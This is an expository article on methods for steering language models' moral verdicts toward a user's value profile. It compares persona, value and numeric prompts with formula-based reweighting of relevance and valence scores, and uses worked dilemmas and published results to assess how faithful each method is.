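# Numeric Value Weights Versus Persona and Value Prompts for Steering the Moral Judgments of Language Models

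## Ways to give a model a value profile, and what counts as faithful steering

Users sometimes describe what someone did, and the language model replies that it was acceptable, wrong, or something in between. People disagree about many such cases, often because they care about the same things to different degrees, so a model with one fixed outlook will suit some users better than others. Steering a model means getting it to judge from an outlook the user has picked.

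There are two main ways to give a model a value profile. A user can describe the outlook in words and let the model make the judgment. Or the user can have the model score each consideration in the case separately, then combine the scores with a formula outside the model, using adjustable weights for how much each consideration counts. Which way works better depends partly on how success is measured, and researchers have used several measures that can give conflicting results.

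### One dilemma and four requests

Suppose a user asks a model whether a woman was right to hide her father's car keys. The father is eighty, his eyesight is failing, and he refuses to stop driving. The user wants the answer to give extra importance to his autonomy, meaning his freedom to run his own life.

A consideration is a value, right, duty or other reason that counts for or against an act. In this case, the considerations are the father's autonomy, the safety of other people on the road, and honesty, since she acted behind his back. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a scoring model named Kaleido, separates two questions about any consideration. Relevance is whether it bears on the situation, and valence is whether it supports or opposes the act. In the paper's example of telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, honesty is relevant and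 opposes the lie, the friend's well-being is relevant and supports it, and economic well-being is not relevant. A relevance score and a valence score express these answers as numbers.

Neither score measures how much a particular person cares about a consideration. The user sets that separately with a weight, a number for how much the consideration counts for a given person or group. Two neighbours could agree that honesty is a reason not to hide the keys, and agree on how strong a reason it is, yet reach opposite verdicts because one of them gives honesty more weight. A value profile is a list of values with the importance that a person or group gives to each.

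With these terms the four possible requests look like this:

| Way of steering | What the user supplies | Who settles the weights | Who applies them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | "Answer as a libertarian." | The model | The model |
| Value prompt | "Prioritize autonomy." | The user names the value, the model settles the amount | The model |
| Numeric prompt | "Give autonomy 70% of the weight and safety 30%." | The user | The model |
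| Reweighting | A weight of 2 for autonomy, 1 for everything else | The user | A formula outside the model |

A persona prompt leaves the most for the model to decide, because the model has to work out which values fit the label and then judge by them. Some persona prompts mention nothing moral. One template tested in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) gives only an age, a gender, an occupation and a hobby, so any shift in values has to come from what the model associates with those facts.

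Value prompts can be worded like persona prompts. *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) uses a prompt that begins "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power" and then briefly describes what valuing power involves. It counts here as a value prompt because the value is the only detail it gives about the person. The user has specified what should matter more, but not how much more or what should give way.

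Numeric prompts are meant to close that gap. A common halfway form sets numeric targets but expresses them in words. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026), for example, sets target strengths from −2 to +2 and words them as "slightly values" or "strongly rejects". *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) argues that a preference like (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) over four values has no natural expression as a single instruction. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a prompt can simply include those numbers. The difficulty is that nothing ensures the model will use them as weights.

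Reweighting ensures that the weights are applied, because the multiplication happens outside the model. In an invented example, the model gives autonomy a relevance of 0.8 and a valence of −0.5, road safety 0.9 and +0.8, and honesty 0.5 and −0.4. The method multiplies relevance by valence by weight for each consideration and adds the results. With every weight at 1, the sum is −0.40 + 0.72 − 0.20 = +0.12, narrowly in favour of hiding the keys. Doubling the weight on autonomy changes the sum to −0.80 + 0.72 − 0.20 = −0.28, which is against hiding them. The model influences the verdict only through its relevance and valence scores, which could be poor.

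Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, built a system similar to this scheme. Their language model scores each candidate answer to a moral question on several values, and a separate function picks the answer whose scores are closest to a target profile, so the model "does not directly make a decision". Matching a profile is not quite the same as adding up weighted reasons, but the division of labour is the same. The scores can be reused for every possible target, of which there were 117,649 in their moral dataset. The other method in their study writes the target into the prompt and needs a new run of the model for each one, so they could test it only on a sample.

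### Two lists of values

Most studies of steering take their values from one of two lists in psychology. Moral foundations theory traces moral judgment to five intuitions (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity), and the version that Adams and colleagues use adds liberty. The other list, by Shalom Schwartz, has ten basic values. *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values* (Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle, 2012) lists them as achievement, power, self-direction, hedonism, stimulation, benevolence, universalism, conformity, security and tradition. A later version of Schwartz's list divides them into 19.

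Autonomy in the car-key case is closest to liberty on the first list and self-direction on the second. Schwartz's values form a circle in which neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones conflict. Self-direction, for example, is near stimulation and opposite conformity. Schwartz (2022) holds that people everywhere feel a tension between openness to change and conservation, two broad regions of the circle. The circle matters for steering because it implies that a change in one human value comes with changes in others.

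### What "faithful" has to include

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gave the current name, steerable pluralism, to the aim that one model should be able to serve many outlooks. A model is steerably pluralistic if the user can supply a question and an attribute (a value, a school of thought, a culture) and get a response that faithfully reflects the attribute. The paper distinguishes this from two other aims, presenting all the reasonable answers at once and reproducing the spread of answers in a population. Sorensen and colleagues worried that developers might train a model so firmly toward one outlook that people who do not share it could not use it.

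"Faithfully reflects" means, in their text, that the response is consistent with the attribute or follows from it. This specifies the direction in which the attribute should push the response, but little about how strongly. For example, a verdict that treats the father's autonomy as sacred and the pedestrians he might hit as a minor concern is consistent with valuing autonomy. Kim and colleagues include strength in their definition. They call a model steerable with intensity if the response expresses each value in the request about as strongly as the user asked. Their definition still doesn't cover values outside the request.

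Steering fidelity is how closely the direction, size and scope of the change in a model's judgments match those of the requested change. The scope is right when values and verdicts that the request doesn't bear on stay the same. For example, if the user asks for more weight on autonomy, the verdict in a forged-signature case where autonomy isn't at stake should not change.

### Miscalibration and side effects

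Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, express this idea geometrically. They represent a text as a point in a space with one axis for each property a user might want to change. The requested change is the vector from the original text to the user's target, and the actual change is the vector from the original text to the model's output. The steering error is the distance between the target and the output.

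That error splits into two parts at right angles to each other. Miscalibration is the part that lies along the requested direction: the model went the right way but too far, or not far enough. A side effect is the part at right angles to the request, movement that nobody asked for. Writing r for the requested change and a for the actual one, the two measures are

- miscalibration = length of the part of (r − a) along r, divided by the length of r
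- side effects = length of the part of (r − a) at right angles to r, divided by the length of a

Chang and colleagues deliberately use different divisors. They divide overshoot by the size of r, the change the user wanted, and stray movement by the size of the model's actual movement. Since r has no component perpendicular to itself, the second measure is the share of the model's movement that was perpendicular to r.

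A small example shows why it is useful to separate miscalibration from side effects when steering values. Suppose two numbers between 0 and 1 measure how much a model's judgments emphasize autonomy and safety. The model starts at (0.4, 0.5), and the user asks for (0.8, 0.5), which means much more emphasis on autonomy and the same emphasis on safety. The steered model ends up at (0.7, 0.1). The requested change is r = (0.4, 0), and the actual change is a = (0.3, −0.4), which has length 0.5. Autonomy fell short of the requested increase by 0.1, so the miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. Safety dropped by 0.4, so the side-effect score is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The total error is √(0.1² + 0.4²), or about 0.41.

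A second model lands at (0.6, 0.5). It moved autonomy only half as far as the user wanted, for a miscalibration of 0.5, but left safety unchanged, and its total error is 0.2. Anyone who measured only autonomy would prefer the first model, although its total error is twice as large.

The same arithmetic shows that value prompts are ambiguous. If the user had wanted autonomy to rise by 0.3 and safety to fall by 0.4, the first model's answer would have been perfect. "Prioritize autonomy" doesn't specify which of the two requests the user is making. It implies some loss to safety when the two values conflict, but not how much. A numeric request at least provides a definite r to compare the answer against.

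Chang and colleagues applied their measures to rewriting. They set 32 goals for each of 64 source texts, making 2,048 requests to change reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, with "slightly" and "much" marking small and large changes. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, had a median steering error of 0.452, against 0.770 for picking levels at random. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters reduced miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.455. Size reduced side effects much less, and the best side-effect score in the Llama family was still 0.718.

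Part of the problem was that properties that usually occur together in writing also changed together in the output. Requests for harder-to-read text that didn't mention formality also made the text more formal. Llama-3.3-70B had an error of 0.404 on requests that matched this correlation and 0.535 on requests that went against it, such as those for text that was harder to read but less formal.

More detailed instructions improved miscalibration in the 8-billion-parameter model, and an explicit instruction to change nothing else reduced side effects somewhat, but side effects stayed severe under every prompt the team tried. When the team sampled many outputs and kept the best one, each doubling of the number of samples lowered the median error by at most 0.031. Reinforcement learning that penalized steering error was more effective. In a simpler test with two properties, it cut the average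 error from 0.300 to 0.119, though the side-effect score rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. The side-effect score before training makes the model look better than it was, because in 13% of cases the model had copied the source text unchanged, which causes no side effects. Steering error and side effects therefore need to be interpreted together.

The study tested text properties, not moral verdicts, on models from 2024 and 2025. Its definitions are useful here, but its results only give reason to suspect similar side effects among moral values. If models link formality to difficulty because the two go together in human writing, they may well link loyalty to authority for the same reason. Unlike reading difficulty, however, how much a judgment favours loyalty can't be measured with a formula. When Kim and colleagues had several language models rate how strongly texts supported or opposed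 given values, the ratings flipped sign between models at a rate of 48%. The rate fell to 29% when the models ranked texts against each other instead. Some apparent side effects on moral values could therefore be errors by the judging model. If valence scores are similarly inconsistent, that is also a problem for reweighting, since its formula takes those scores as given.

Pan and colleagues come closer, because they measured side effects among values. They used activation steering rather than prompts or reweighting. This technique adds a direction to the numbers inside the model as it writes. They then measured whether answers to climate questions put more emphasis on the target value and on three others. They obtained one set of directions by comparing the model's internal state under value-specific persona prompts with its state under neutral prompts. In the sets built from such contrasts,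 directions for different values had overlaps of 0.70 to 0.85, where 1 means identical. Prompts for quite different values seem to have pushed the model in largely the same direction.

Pan and colleagues score steering as the effect on the target value minus the average effect on the other values, where 50% means no change. Plain steering reached 55.2% on the target and 49.4% on the rest. Correcting for the overlap changed these to 56.8% and 42.9%, which raised the score from 5.9 to 14.0 points. Most of that gain came from lowering the other values. Pan and colleagues count this as success, but under the geometry of Chang and colleagues, an unrequested fall in another value is as much a side effect as an unrequested rise.

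### Faithful to the request or faithful to people

Some studies measure steerability without setting a target. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) measures the gap between a model's answers under a prompt that favours government power and its answers under a prompt that favours individual rights. This gap shows how easily prompts shift a model's answers. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, resisted such prompts in English but moved much more in other languages. However, a wider gap does not show more faithful steering, because the study does not specify how far the answers should move.

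Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, call this point "Movement Is Not Fidelity" and give a check for prompts that name a group. The check measures the distance between the model's answers and the real group's answers before prompting, then subtracts the distance after prompting. A positive result means the prompt brought the model closer to the group. Suppose 60% of conservatives think the daughter was right to hide the keys, and the model agrees 50% of the time unprompted but 95% of the time when told to "answer as a conservative". The prompt moved the model 45 points in the correct direction, but it overshot and produced a caricature. The distance to actual conservatives grew from 10 points to 35, so the check returns −25.

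This check needs a survey of conservatives. "Prioritize autonomy" has no corresponding population to survey, and Wu and Bodhwani say that fidelity to a role or value calls for different evidence. Sorensen and colleagues had already noted in the *Roadmap* that an ethical framework may allow only one faithful answer to a hard case, while a population may remain divided about it. Fidelity to a stated specification therefore means that the judgments changed as the instruction or weights required, while fidelity to the real people whom a label names means that the model's judgments match theirs.

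A method can meet the second and fail the first. Rozen and colleagues gave models a 57-item questionnaire that psychologists use to measure Schwartz's values, and told them to answer as a person who cares about one particular value. The models' scores rose for that value and its neighbours on the circle and fell for opposing values, much as in data from 53,472 people. Yehudai and colleagues found the same pattern in seven models, with similarity to the human structure between about 77 and 88 out of 100 under their best method of simulating a population. This is a success for a psychologist who wants a believable person, but not for a user who wanted more weight on autonomy and no other change, because the model also gives less weight to conformity. The fact that self-directed people tend to care less about conformity is no reason to think this user wants to care less about it too.

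The opposite failure, in which a formula exactly applies weights that misrepresent people, is just as easy to produce. Suppose an operator decides that conservatives are people who prize authority, triples the weight on authority, and recomputes. *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009) found across four studies that liberals relied most on care and fairness, while conservatives drew on all five foundations more equally. Tripling one weight therefore misrepresents a fairly even profile, and applying the formula exactly doesn't correct that mistake. A single set of weights also returns a single verdict even where real conservatives split 60% to 40%.

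Even the first standard is hard to check from verdicts alone. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of how well models adopt the decision policies of different organizations, found that in one domain models' outputs were similarly accurate even though the models followed the stated policy to very different degrees. In the car-key case, a model that condemns the daughter for her secrecy gives the same verdict as one that condemns her for overriding her father. To distinguish the two models, we would need further cases in which honesty and autonomy favor different verdicts.

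## Theory: what changing the weights in a sum guarantees

With reweighting, anyone can see whether honesty or autonomy produced a verdict by reading the number that each consideration contributed to the sum. A user can also work out what a change of weights will do before making it. But the numbers themselves may be poor, and most problems with reweighting come from them.

### Where the scores come from

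Kaleido, from 2023, is an early example of a model that produces suitable scores. Sorensen and colleagues took about 31,000 situations that people had typed into the public demo of Delphi, an older system that gave moral verdicts, and had GPT-4 list the values, rights and duties that bear on each one. In their scheme, values are goods people pursue, such as happiness; rights are claims people have on others; and duties are obligations people owe. GPT-4 produced 218,000 entries and marked whether each one supported the act, opposed it, or could go either way. The team then trained Kaleido on these entries as a set of small open models, the largest with 11 billion parameters. A current model could do the same scoring, probably better.

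Given a new situation, Kaleido generates 100 candidate values, rights and duties. Each candidate's relevance score is the probability that the model gives to "relevant" rather than "irrelevant". The system discards candidates with low relevance, then any that closely resemble one it has already kept, which leaves about eight. For valence, the model gives probabilities to "supports", "opposes" and "either". Subtracting the probability of "opposes" from that of "supports" gives a single number between −1 and +1.

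The scores depend on the details of the case. For "Leticia kisses Marco", Kaleido rates consent as relevant but able to support or oppose the act, and health as hardly relevant. If the description adds that Marco doesn't agree, Kaleido rates consent as opposing the act. If it adds that Marco is sick, Kaleido rates health as relevant and opposing the act.

Sorensen and colleagues designed Kaleido mainly to display considerations, but they also showed how to get a verdict from it, with the same kind of sum as in the car-key case. Users can give a weight of zero to any value they want to ignore. Allowing other weights as well gives the general rule:

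V = the sum, over all considerations, of weight × relevance × valence

By convention, the act is acceptable when V is above zero. A simple statistical correction to Kaleido's outputs raised their accuracy from 48.2% to 63.0% on one collection of judgments about social norms, so the raw scores contained useful information but the boundaries between verdicts were in the wrong places.

The formula is also a choice. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) multiplies two such quantities on the ground that both act as weights. Multiplying also has a sensible result, since an irrelevant consideration drops out however strong its valence. Adding up the products is more open to dispute. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) combines Kaleido's scores under several rules, treating each value as a group of voters and its relevance as the group's voting power.

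### A daughter, her father and a care home

Suppose a daughter moves her frail father into a care home against his wishes. He has fallen twice, and she can't be with him during the day. She told him the stay would be short, though she doubted it. The scores below are invented. The last column gives the weight at which the verdict changes if every other weight stays at 1.

| Consideration | Relevance | Valence | Relevance × valence | Flip point |
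|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.9 | +0.8 | +0.72 | 0.92 |
| Autonomy | 0.9 | −0.8 | −0.72 | 1.08 |
| Family duty | 0.6 | +0.3 | +0.18 | 0.67 |
| Honesty | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.12 | 1.50 |

With equal weights, V is 0.72 − 0.72 + 0.18 − 0.12 = +0.06, so the move is narrowly acceptable. Doubling the weight on autonomy subtracts another 0.72 and gives −0.66, so the move is wrong.

### What a user can know in advance

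Changing one weight changes V by that change times the consideration's relevance and valence. Relevance is never negative, so the sign of the valence score determines whether more weight raises or lowers V. Autonomy's valence is negative here, so each extra 0.1 of weight on it lowers V by 0.072, counting further against the move.

The flip point is the weight on autonomy at which V equals zero. Everything except autonomy sums to 0.72 + 0.18 − 0.12 = 0.78, and autonomy subtracts 0.72 per unit of weight, so V reaches zero at a weight of 0.78 / 0.72, or about 1.08. Analysts in other fields use the same calculation to test how far a ranking depends on its weights. *A Framework for Evaluating the Siting of Fusion Power* (2026), for example, divides the gap between two sites' totals by the gap between their scores on a criterion to find the smallest change in that criterion's weight that would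 make the sites swap places.

If the weights on autonomy and safety both change while those on honesty and family duty stay at 1, the daughter's act is wrong whenever the weight on autonomy exceeds the weight on safety by more than about 0.08. A user who cares a great deal about both autonomy and safety therefore gets the same verdict as one who cares moderately about both, if the gap between the two weights is the same.

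Some verdicts have no flip point. For "Stealing candy from a baby", Kaleido listed seven considerations and marked them all as opposing the act. No set of positive weights can make a sum of negative numbers positive, so every value profile gives a verdict against the theft. This is reassuring here, but it also means that the scores determine which verdicts a user can reach by changing the weights.

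Raising a weight may not change which of two acts scores higher, because it may raise both scores equally. The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a British government manual on decisions with several criteria, gives the example of a family buying a toaster. The father wants the Philips to win, so his daughter doubles the weight on even toasting, where it has the top score. But the front-runner, a Tefal, also has the top score there and gains just as much. Similarly, if the daughter in the care-home case were choosing between the home and a live-in nurse whom her father had refused just as firmly, changing the weight on autonomy would not affect which option scored higher.

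Reweighting also doesn't change the other terms. When the weight on autonomy doubles, safety still contributes +0.72 and honesty −0.12. If each term is an axis in the geometry of Chang and colleagues, the side effect is exactly zero. The change also has the right scope, because verdicts stay the same in any case where autonomy isn't relevant. Some systems require the weights to sum to 100%, so raising one lowers the rest. This shrinks V but can't change the verdict, because dividing every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the sign of the sum.

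Finally, the same stored scores and weights always give the same verdict, and the same scores can be used for every profile, as in the system Adams and colleagues built. If each of the four weights can be 0.5, 1 or 2, there are 81 profiles, and a spreadsheet can evaluate them all. The move is acceptable under 45 profiles and wrong under 36. Whenever safety and autonomy have different weights, the one with the larger weight determines the verdict. Family duty and honesty affect the verdict only when those two weights are equal.

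### Errors in the scores

Suppose the model gives autonomy a relevance of 0.6 when 0.9 would be right. Autonomy then contributes −0.48, and its flip point moves from 1.08 to about 1.63. A user who sets the weight at 1.5 should get 0.78 − 1.08 = −0.30, a clear verdict against the daughter. The system applies that weight exactly but returns 0.78 − 0.72 = +0.06, a verdict in her favor.

If the model always understated autonomy by a third, the user could correct this by multiplying the weight by 1.5. But if it understates autonomy for elderly people and not for teenagers, no single weight corrects both. A wrong sign is worse, since raising the weight then pushes the verdict the wrong way. One of Kaleido's published outputs is about a driver who honks ten times after another car cuts in. It marks "Respect for others" as opposing the honking, even though its explanation is that honking may show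 respect for others on the road. A user who found the honking respectful and gave respect more weight would get a harsher verdict on it.

Relevance scores are the weaker of Kaleido's two kinds of score. In training, the considerations GPT-4 had listed for a situation counted as relevant, and considerations from other situations counted as irrelevant. The score is therefore closer to an estimate of whether GPT-4 would list a consideration than to a measure of how much it matters. Sorensen and colleagues had people judge 700 items, with 18 judgments on each. The correlation between the model's relevance score and the share of people who called the item relevant was only 0.25 to 0.31, depending on model size. This may somewhat understate the quality of the scores, because people seem to have found most of the items relevant, which left little variation to predict.

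Valence did much better, with people accepting 92% of the labels from the main 3-billion-parameter model. Even so, if errors were independent, about half of cases with eight considerations would have at least one wrong label in the sum. Many of these errors would be harmless, such as "either" in place of "supports" on a minor point.

How much an error matters depends on how close the case is. At equal weights, an error of just over 0.06 in any of the four products could reverse the verdict on the daughter. With autonomy doubled, its negative product would have to shrink in magnitude from 0.72 to below 0.39 before the verdict changed. The Department for Communities and Local Government notes that models with many criteria are often insensitive to individual scores and weights, partly because changes in one score are masked by the others. This helps keep verdicts accurate in lopsided cases,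 but users are most likely to want steering in close ones, where small errors can change the verdict.

### One reason under several names

Suppose the model lists both "safety" and "the father's right to be safe", and scores each at +0.72. The danger of another fall now counts twice. The terms other than autonomy add up to 1.50, which raises autonomy's flip point to about 2.08. Doubling the weight on autonomy was more than enough to flip the verdict before, but now the total is +0.06 and the verdict still favours the daughter.

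Kaleido is prone to this because its filter for near-duplicates compares values only with values, rights with rights and duties with duties. For driving at the maximum speed of the road, it listed safety as both a value and a right, each opposing the action. It also listed rule-following, law-abiding behaviour and a duty to follow traffic laws. In the candy case, it listed respect for property as a value, a right and a duty. Wu and Bodhwani describe the same problem in systems that average the answers of several simulated perspectives with equal weights. Splitting one perspective in two can raise its influence without changing any opinion.

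Not every criterion that looks similar to another should be deleted. The British manual suggests checking whether two criteria are really one by imagining two options that are equal on the first criterion but differ on the second. If you still prefer one option, the second criterion adds something. For instance, a father could be physically safe in a home that ignored his complaints about his care, so his right to be safe might count for something beyond his safety.

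Weights are also harder to apply when the model words its values freely. GPT-4's entries include about 4,200 differently worded values, 4,600 rights and 12,800 duties, and one cluster of 87 entries is about respect for autonomy. A weight on the exact label "autonomy" would miss "individual freedom" and "right to personal autonomy". Someone has to decide which labels the weight covers, and that decision can affect a verdict as much as the weight does. A fixed list of values, such as Schwartz's ten, avoids this problem by asking for one score per value, but something like a promise may not fit any of them well.

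### Considerations that are not on the list

Years ago, the daughter promised her father that she would never put him in a home. If the model doesn't list the promise, the promise contributes nothing to the sum at any weight. If the model had listed it and scored it at −0.30, the sum at equal weights would have been −0.24 instead of +0.06. The user could get the same verdict by raising the weight on honesty to 3.5, but that weight would distort every other case in which honesty matters. Wu and Bodhwani say that in systems that combine perspectives, later weighting can't recover a perspective that was never included.

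It is hard to say how often a list like Kaleido's leaves something out. Sorensen and colleagues asked crowdworkers who were checking the quality of GPT-4's entries to add anything missing, and they did so only 0.35% of the time. In a separate study, they asked more than 600 people of varied backgrounds whether they had an opinion or perspective that the entries did not represent, and people said yes 30% of the time. Many who said yes didn't say what was missing, and some of the answers, such as "do what is correct", don't name a value, right or duty, so 30% is probably too high as a rate of missing considerations. The 0.35% is probably too low, since thinking of something absent is harder than judging what is present.

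Research on ordinary decisions supports that last suspicion. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to list every objective that mattered to them in choosing a business school, then showed them a master list of 28. The 62 students who completed the task correctly listed 7.4 objectives on average. They then ticked 13.6 on the master list as relevant, including 7.6 that they had not thought of until they saw them. Of these students, 71% had overlooked at least one of their own top five objectives. Choosing a school is not a moral dilemma, but if people forget this much about their own plans, a user can't be relied on to notice what the model's list leaves out. The result also supports using such lists, because they may remind users of considerations they care about but would have left out.

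### What a weight of 2 means

Suppose the scoring model rates autonomy from −10 to +10 and everything else from −1 to +1. Autonomy now contributes −7.2, V is −6.42 at equal weights, and the flip point is 0.108. Neither the father's situation nor what the user cares about has changed. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* (2008) makes the general point that, even when the weights stay constant, a ranking based on weighted averages depends on the scales chosen for the scores.

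A weight is therefore an exchange rate between two scales. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as how much one objective must gain to make up for a loss on another. "Autonomy is twice as important as safety" doesn't specify such a rate because it leaves out the amounts of autonomy and safety being compared. The usual remedy is swing weighting, in which people compare the full distance from worst to best on one scale with the full distance on another. In the British manual's example, a buyer is choosing among five cars. Price may matter a lot to the buyer in general, but it should get little weight if the cars differ by only £200, and should probably get more if they differ by £2,000. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* found that people who simply rate importance tend to ignore such ranges.

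Kaleido's scales are especially hard to interpret because its scores are probabilities. A valence of −0.9 means that the model assigns a high probability to the consideration opposing the act, not that the consideration is a strong reason against it. A white lie could score close to −1 on honesty, because nearly everyone would agree that it goes against honesty, even if that is a very weak reason not to tell it. Multiplying the score by a weight treats the probability as a measure of the reason's strength.

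The scale can also shift when the operator switches to a different model. Sorensen and colleagues found that their 11-billion-parameter version gave much more confident relevance scores than the smaller ones. Suppose that in the care-home case, a more confident model changes the relevance of safety and autonomy from 0.9 to 0.99, family duty from 0.6 to 0.8, and honesty from 0.3 to 0.1. Autonomy's flip point would rise from 1.08 to about 1.25. A user with a saved weight of 1.2 would then see the verdict reverse without changing any setting.

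### Reasons that do not add up

Adding the terms also assumes additivity, that each consideration contributes a fixed amount whatever else is present. The Department for Communities and Local Government similarly requires, for its own weighted sums, that a person be able to score the options on one criterion without knowing their scores on the others. It gives trifle as an example where this condition fails. The pleasure of eating a trifle depends on the proportions of jelly, custard and sponge, so no weighted sum of the amounts will rank trifles correctly.

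In the daughter's case, the size of the honesty term may depend on the autonomy term. Telling her father that the stay would be short is a minor deception if he is content to go, but a serious one if it is how she got him to go. A scoring model that reads the whole story could allow for this by giving honesty a larger score, but the formula would still treat that score as fixed when the user changed the weight on autonomy. The manual's simplest repair is to merge the two criteria into one, such as "tricking him out of his choice", but the user could then no longer weight them separately. Only experiments can show how often moral judgments break the condition.

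A weighted sum also represents absolute principles poorly. Some people hold that nobody may move a competent adult against his will, whatever the benefits. In the care-home case, any autonomy weight above 1.08 gives their verdict. But if the autonomy term in another case were −0.05 and the opposing reasons totaled +1.5, the weight would have to exceed 30. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* notes that enforcing such a principle through weights might require an infinite weight. A separate rule that rejects the act before anything is added would represent this view better, and the British manual recommends something similar for options that fall below a minimum standard.

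### Same weights, different views of the case

Reweighting gives every user the same scores and varies only the weights. It therefore suits neighbours who disagree only about what matters most in the father's situation, but not neighbours who disagree about how likely he is to fall again, or about whether a man with early memory loss is really choosing when he says no.

Suppose a neighbour with equal weights thinks the risk of another fall is modest, so safety contributes +0.45. Her total is 0.45 − 0.72 + 0.18 − 0.12 = −0.21, and she thinks the daughter was wrong. To reproduce that verdict from the shared scores, an operator would have to raise her autonomy weight above 1.08 or change another weight unnecessarily. The system would then represent her as valuing autonomy more than safety, and would mispredict her verdicts in cases where she and the model agree about the risks.

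*Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (2024) records how important each value is to an agent in general separately from how the agent assesses a particular proposition in light of that value. The Department for Communities and Local Government reports that interest groups disagree about some scores, though more often about weights. If moral disagreements follow the same pattern, shared scores are a reasonable first approximation but will fail in some cases.

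The data behind Kaleido hint at where they might fail. Sorensen and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with GPT-4's claims about particular situations. One claim was that a duty to protect life supports feeding or sheltering a fugitive in Pennsylvania in 1851, when federal law punished people who helped slaves escape. Among those who saw it, 16 of 17 liberals and 7 of 17 conservatives agreed. Another claim was that giving people things for free may undermine personal responsibility, and 8 of 9 conservatives and 4 of 16 liberals agreed. These are disagreements about what a value implies in a given case, which is what a valence score is meant to record. But the two claims are among the most divided of 683 items, and so few people judged each one that some gaps this large would occur by chance. Across all the items, agreement didn't differ significantly between political groups.

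An operator could let the scores vary from person to person, but would then need a source for them. If the operator asks the model to score the case as a conservative would, this brings back the persona prompt at an earlier step, along with whatever the model associates with conservatives. If real users score every case, the model has little left to do.

A weighted sum therefore follows its weights by construction, even when the scores are bad. To test whether it also matches a person's judgments, a researcher has to collect that person's verdicts on cases that were not used to set the weights and count how often the formula gives the same verdict.

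## Direct comparisons of scored choices and prompted choices

The most direct way to compare scoring with prompting is to give the same model the same cases under each method and count how often each method produces the verdict that a profile calls for. Adams and colleagues came closest to this on moral questions when they compared their scoring system with prompts, but they used target levels instead of weights and crowdworkers' labels instead of a real person's verdicts.

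### From a corpus of chatbot answers to a test

The cases come from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection of questions that people posted on the forum AskReddit, paired with chatbot answers. One question is whether it is better to end a relationship amicably or to burn all your bridges. One answer is to part amicably and try to stay friends, and the other is to burn the bridges. Only 2,325 of the corpus's 35,411 different questions have at least two different answers to choose between.

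Three crowdworkers had annotated each answer. Each annotation contains a rule of thumb, such as that people should end relationships respectfully, and records whether the answer agrees with the rule and which of the six moral foundations the rule involves. Adams and colleagues turned these annotations into a numeric label for each foundation. An annotation counts as +1 if the answer agrees with a rule involving that foundation, −1 if it disagrees, and 0 otherwise. The team added the three numbers, which gives a sum between −3 and +3, and rescaled the sum to run from 0 to 1. For example, if the answer agrees with two workers' rules about care and the third worker's rule does not involve care, the answer's care label is (2 + 3) / 6, or about 0.83.

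Each of the six foundations has seven possible levels. The team sampled 336 test cases so that each of the 42 combinations of foundation and level would appear at least eight times.

A target sets a level for one or more foundations, such as 0.5 for care and 1 for liberty. The correct answer to a case is the one whose labels are closest to the target.

### Choosing by distance and choosing by instruction

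In the scoring method, the model rates every answer from 0 to 100 on one foundation at a time. The prompt defines the foundation, sets 50 as neutral, and includes five worked examples from similar cases. The model receives the competing answers side by side, but not the target, and writes a sentence of reasoning before each score.

A program then rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and picks the answer with the smallest Euclidean distance from the target. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences on each foundation.

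In the paper's sample output for the break-up question, the amicable answer scores 0.83 on care and the bridge-burning answer scores 0. Suppose the amicable answer scores 0.5 on liberty and the bridge-burning answer scores 0.83 (both liberty scores are invented). If the target is 0.5 on care and 1 on liberty, the amicable answer's distance from it is √(0.33² + 0.5²), or about 0.60. The bridge-burning answer's distance is √(0.5² + 0.17²), or about 0.53, so the program picks the bridge-burning answer because it is closer.

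The prompted method states the target as written criteria. For a high care target, the prompt tells the model to select the response that "strongly demonstrates care". The model gives a sentence of reasoning and names its choice. In the main comparison, the team sampled the model five times under each method, then averaged the scores for the scored method and took the majority choice for the prompted method.

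### Small gains on moral cases

The main comparison used 60 moral targets, ten for each number of foundations from one to six. Adams and colleagues also ran both methods on 500 cases from HelpSteer2, a dataset that labels chatbot answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, with the standard deviation across targets after the ± sign.

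| Cases | Model | Prompted | Scored | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 55.1 ± 5.3 | 58.1 ± 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Moral | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 54.8 ± 5.3 | 58.9 ± 5.4 | 4.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 52.0 ± 4.8 | 59.0 ± 5.7 | 7.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 57.2 ± 9.7 | 68.4 ± 6.9 | 11.2 |

Scoring did better in all four comparisons, but neither method did well on the moral cases. Random guessing is right half the time on two-answer questions, so prompting beat chance by about 5 percentage points and scoring by 8 or 9. A 3-point gap is about ten of the 336 cases.

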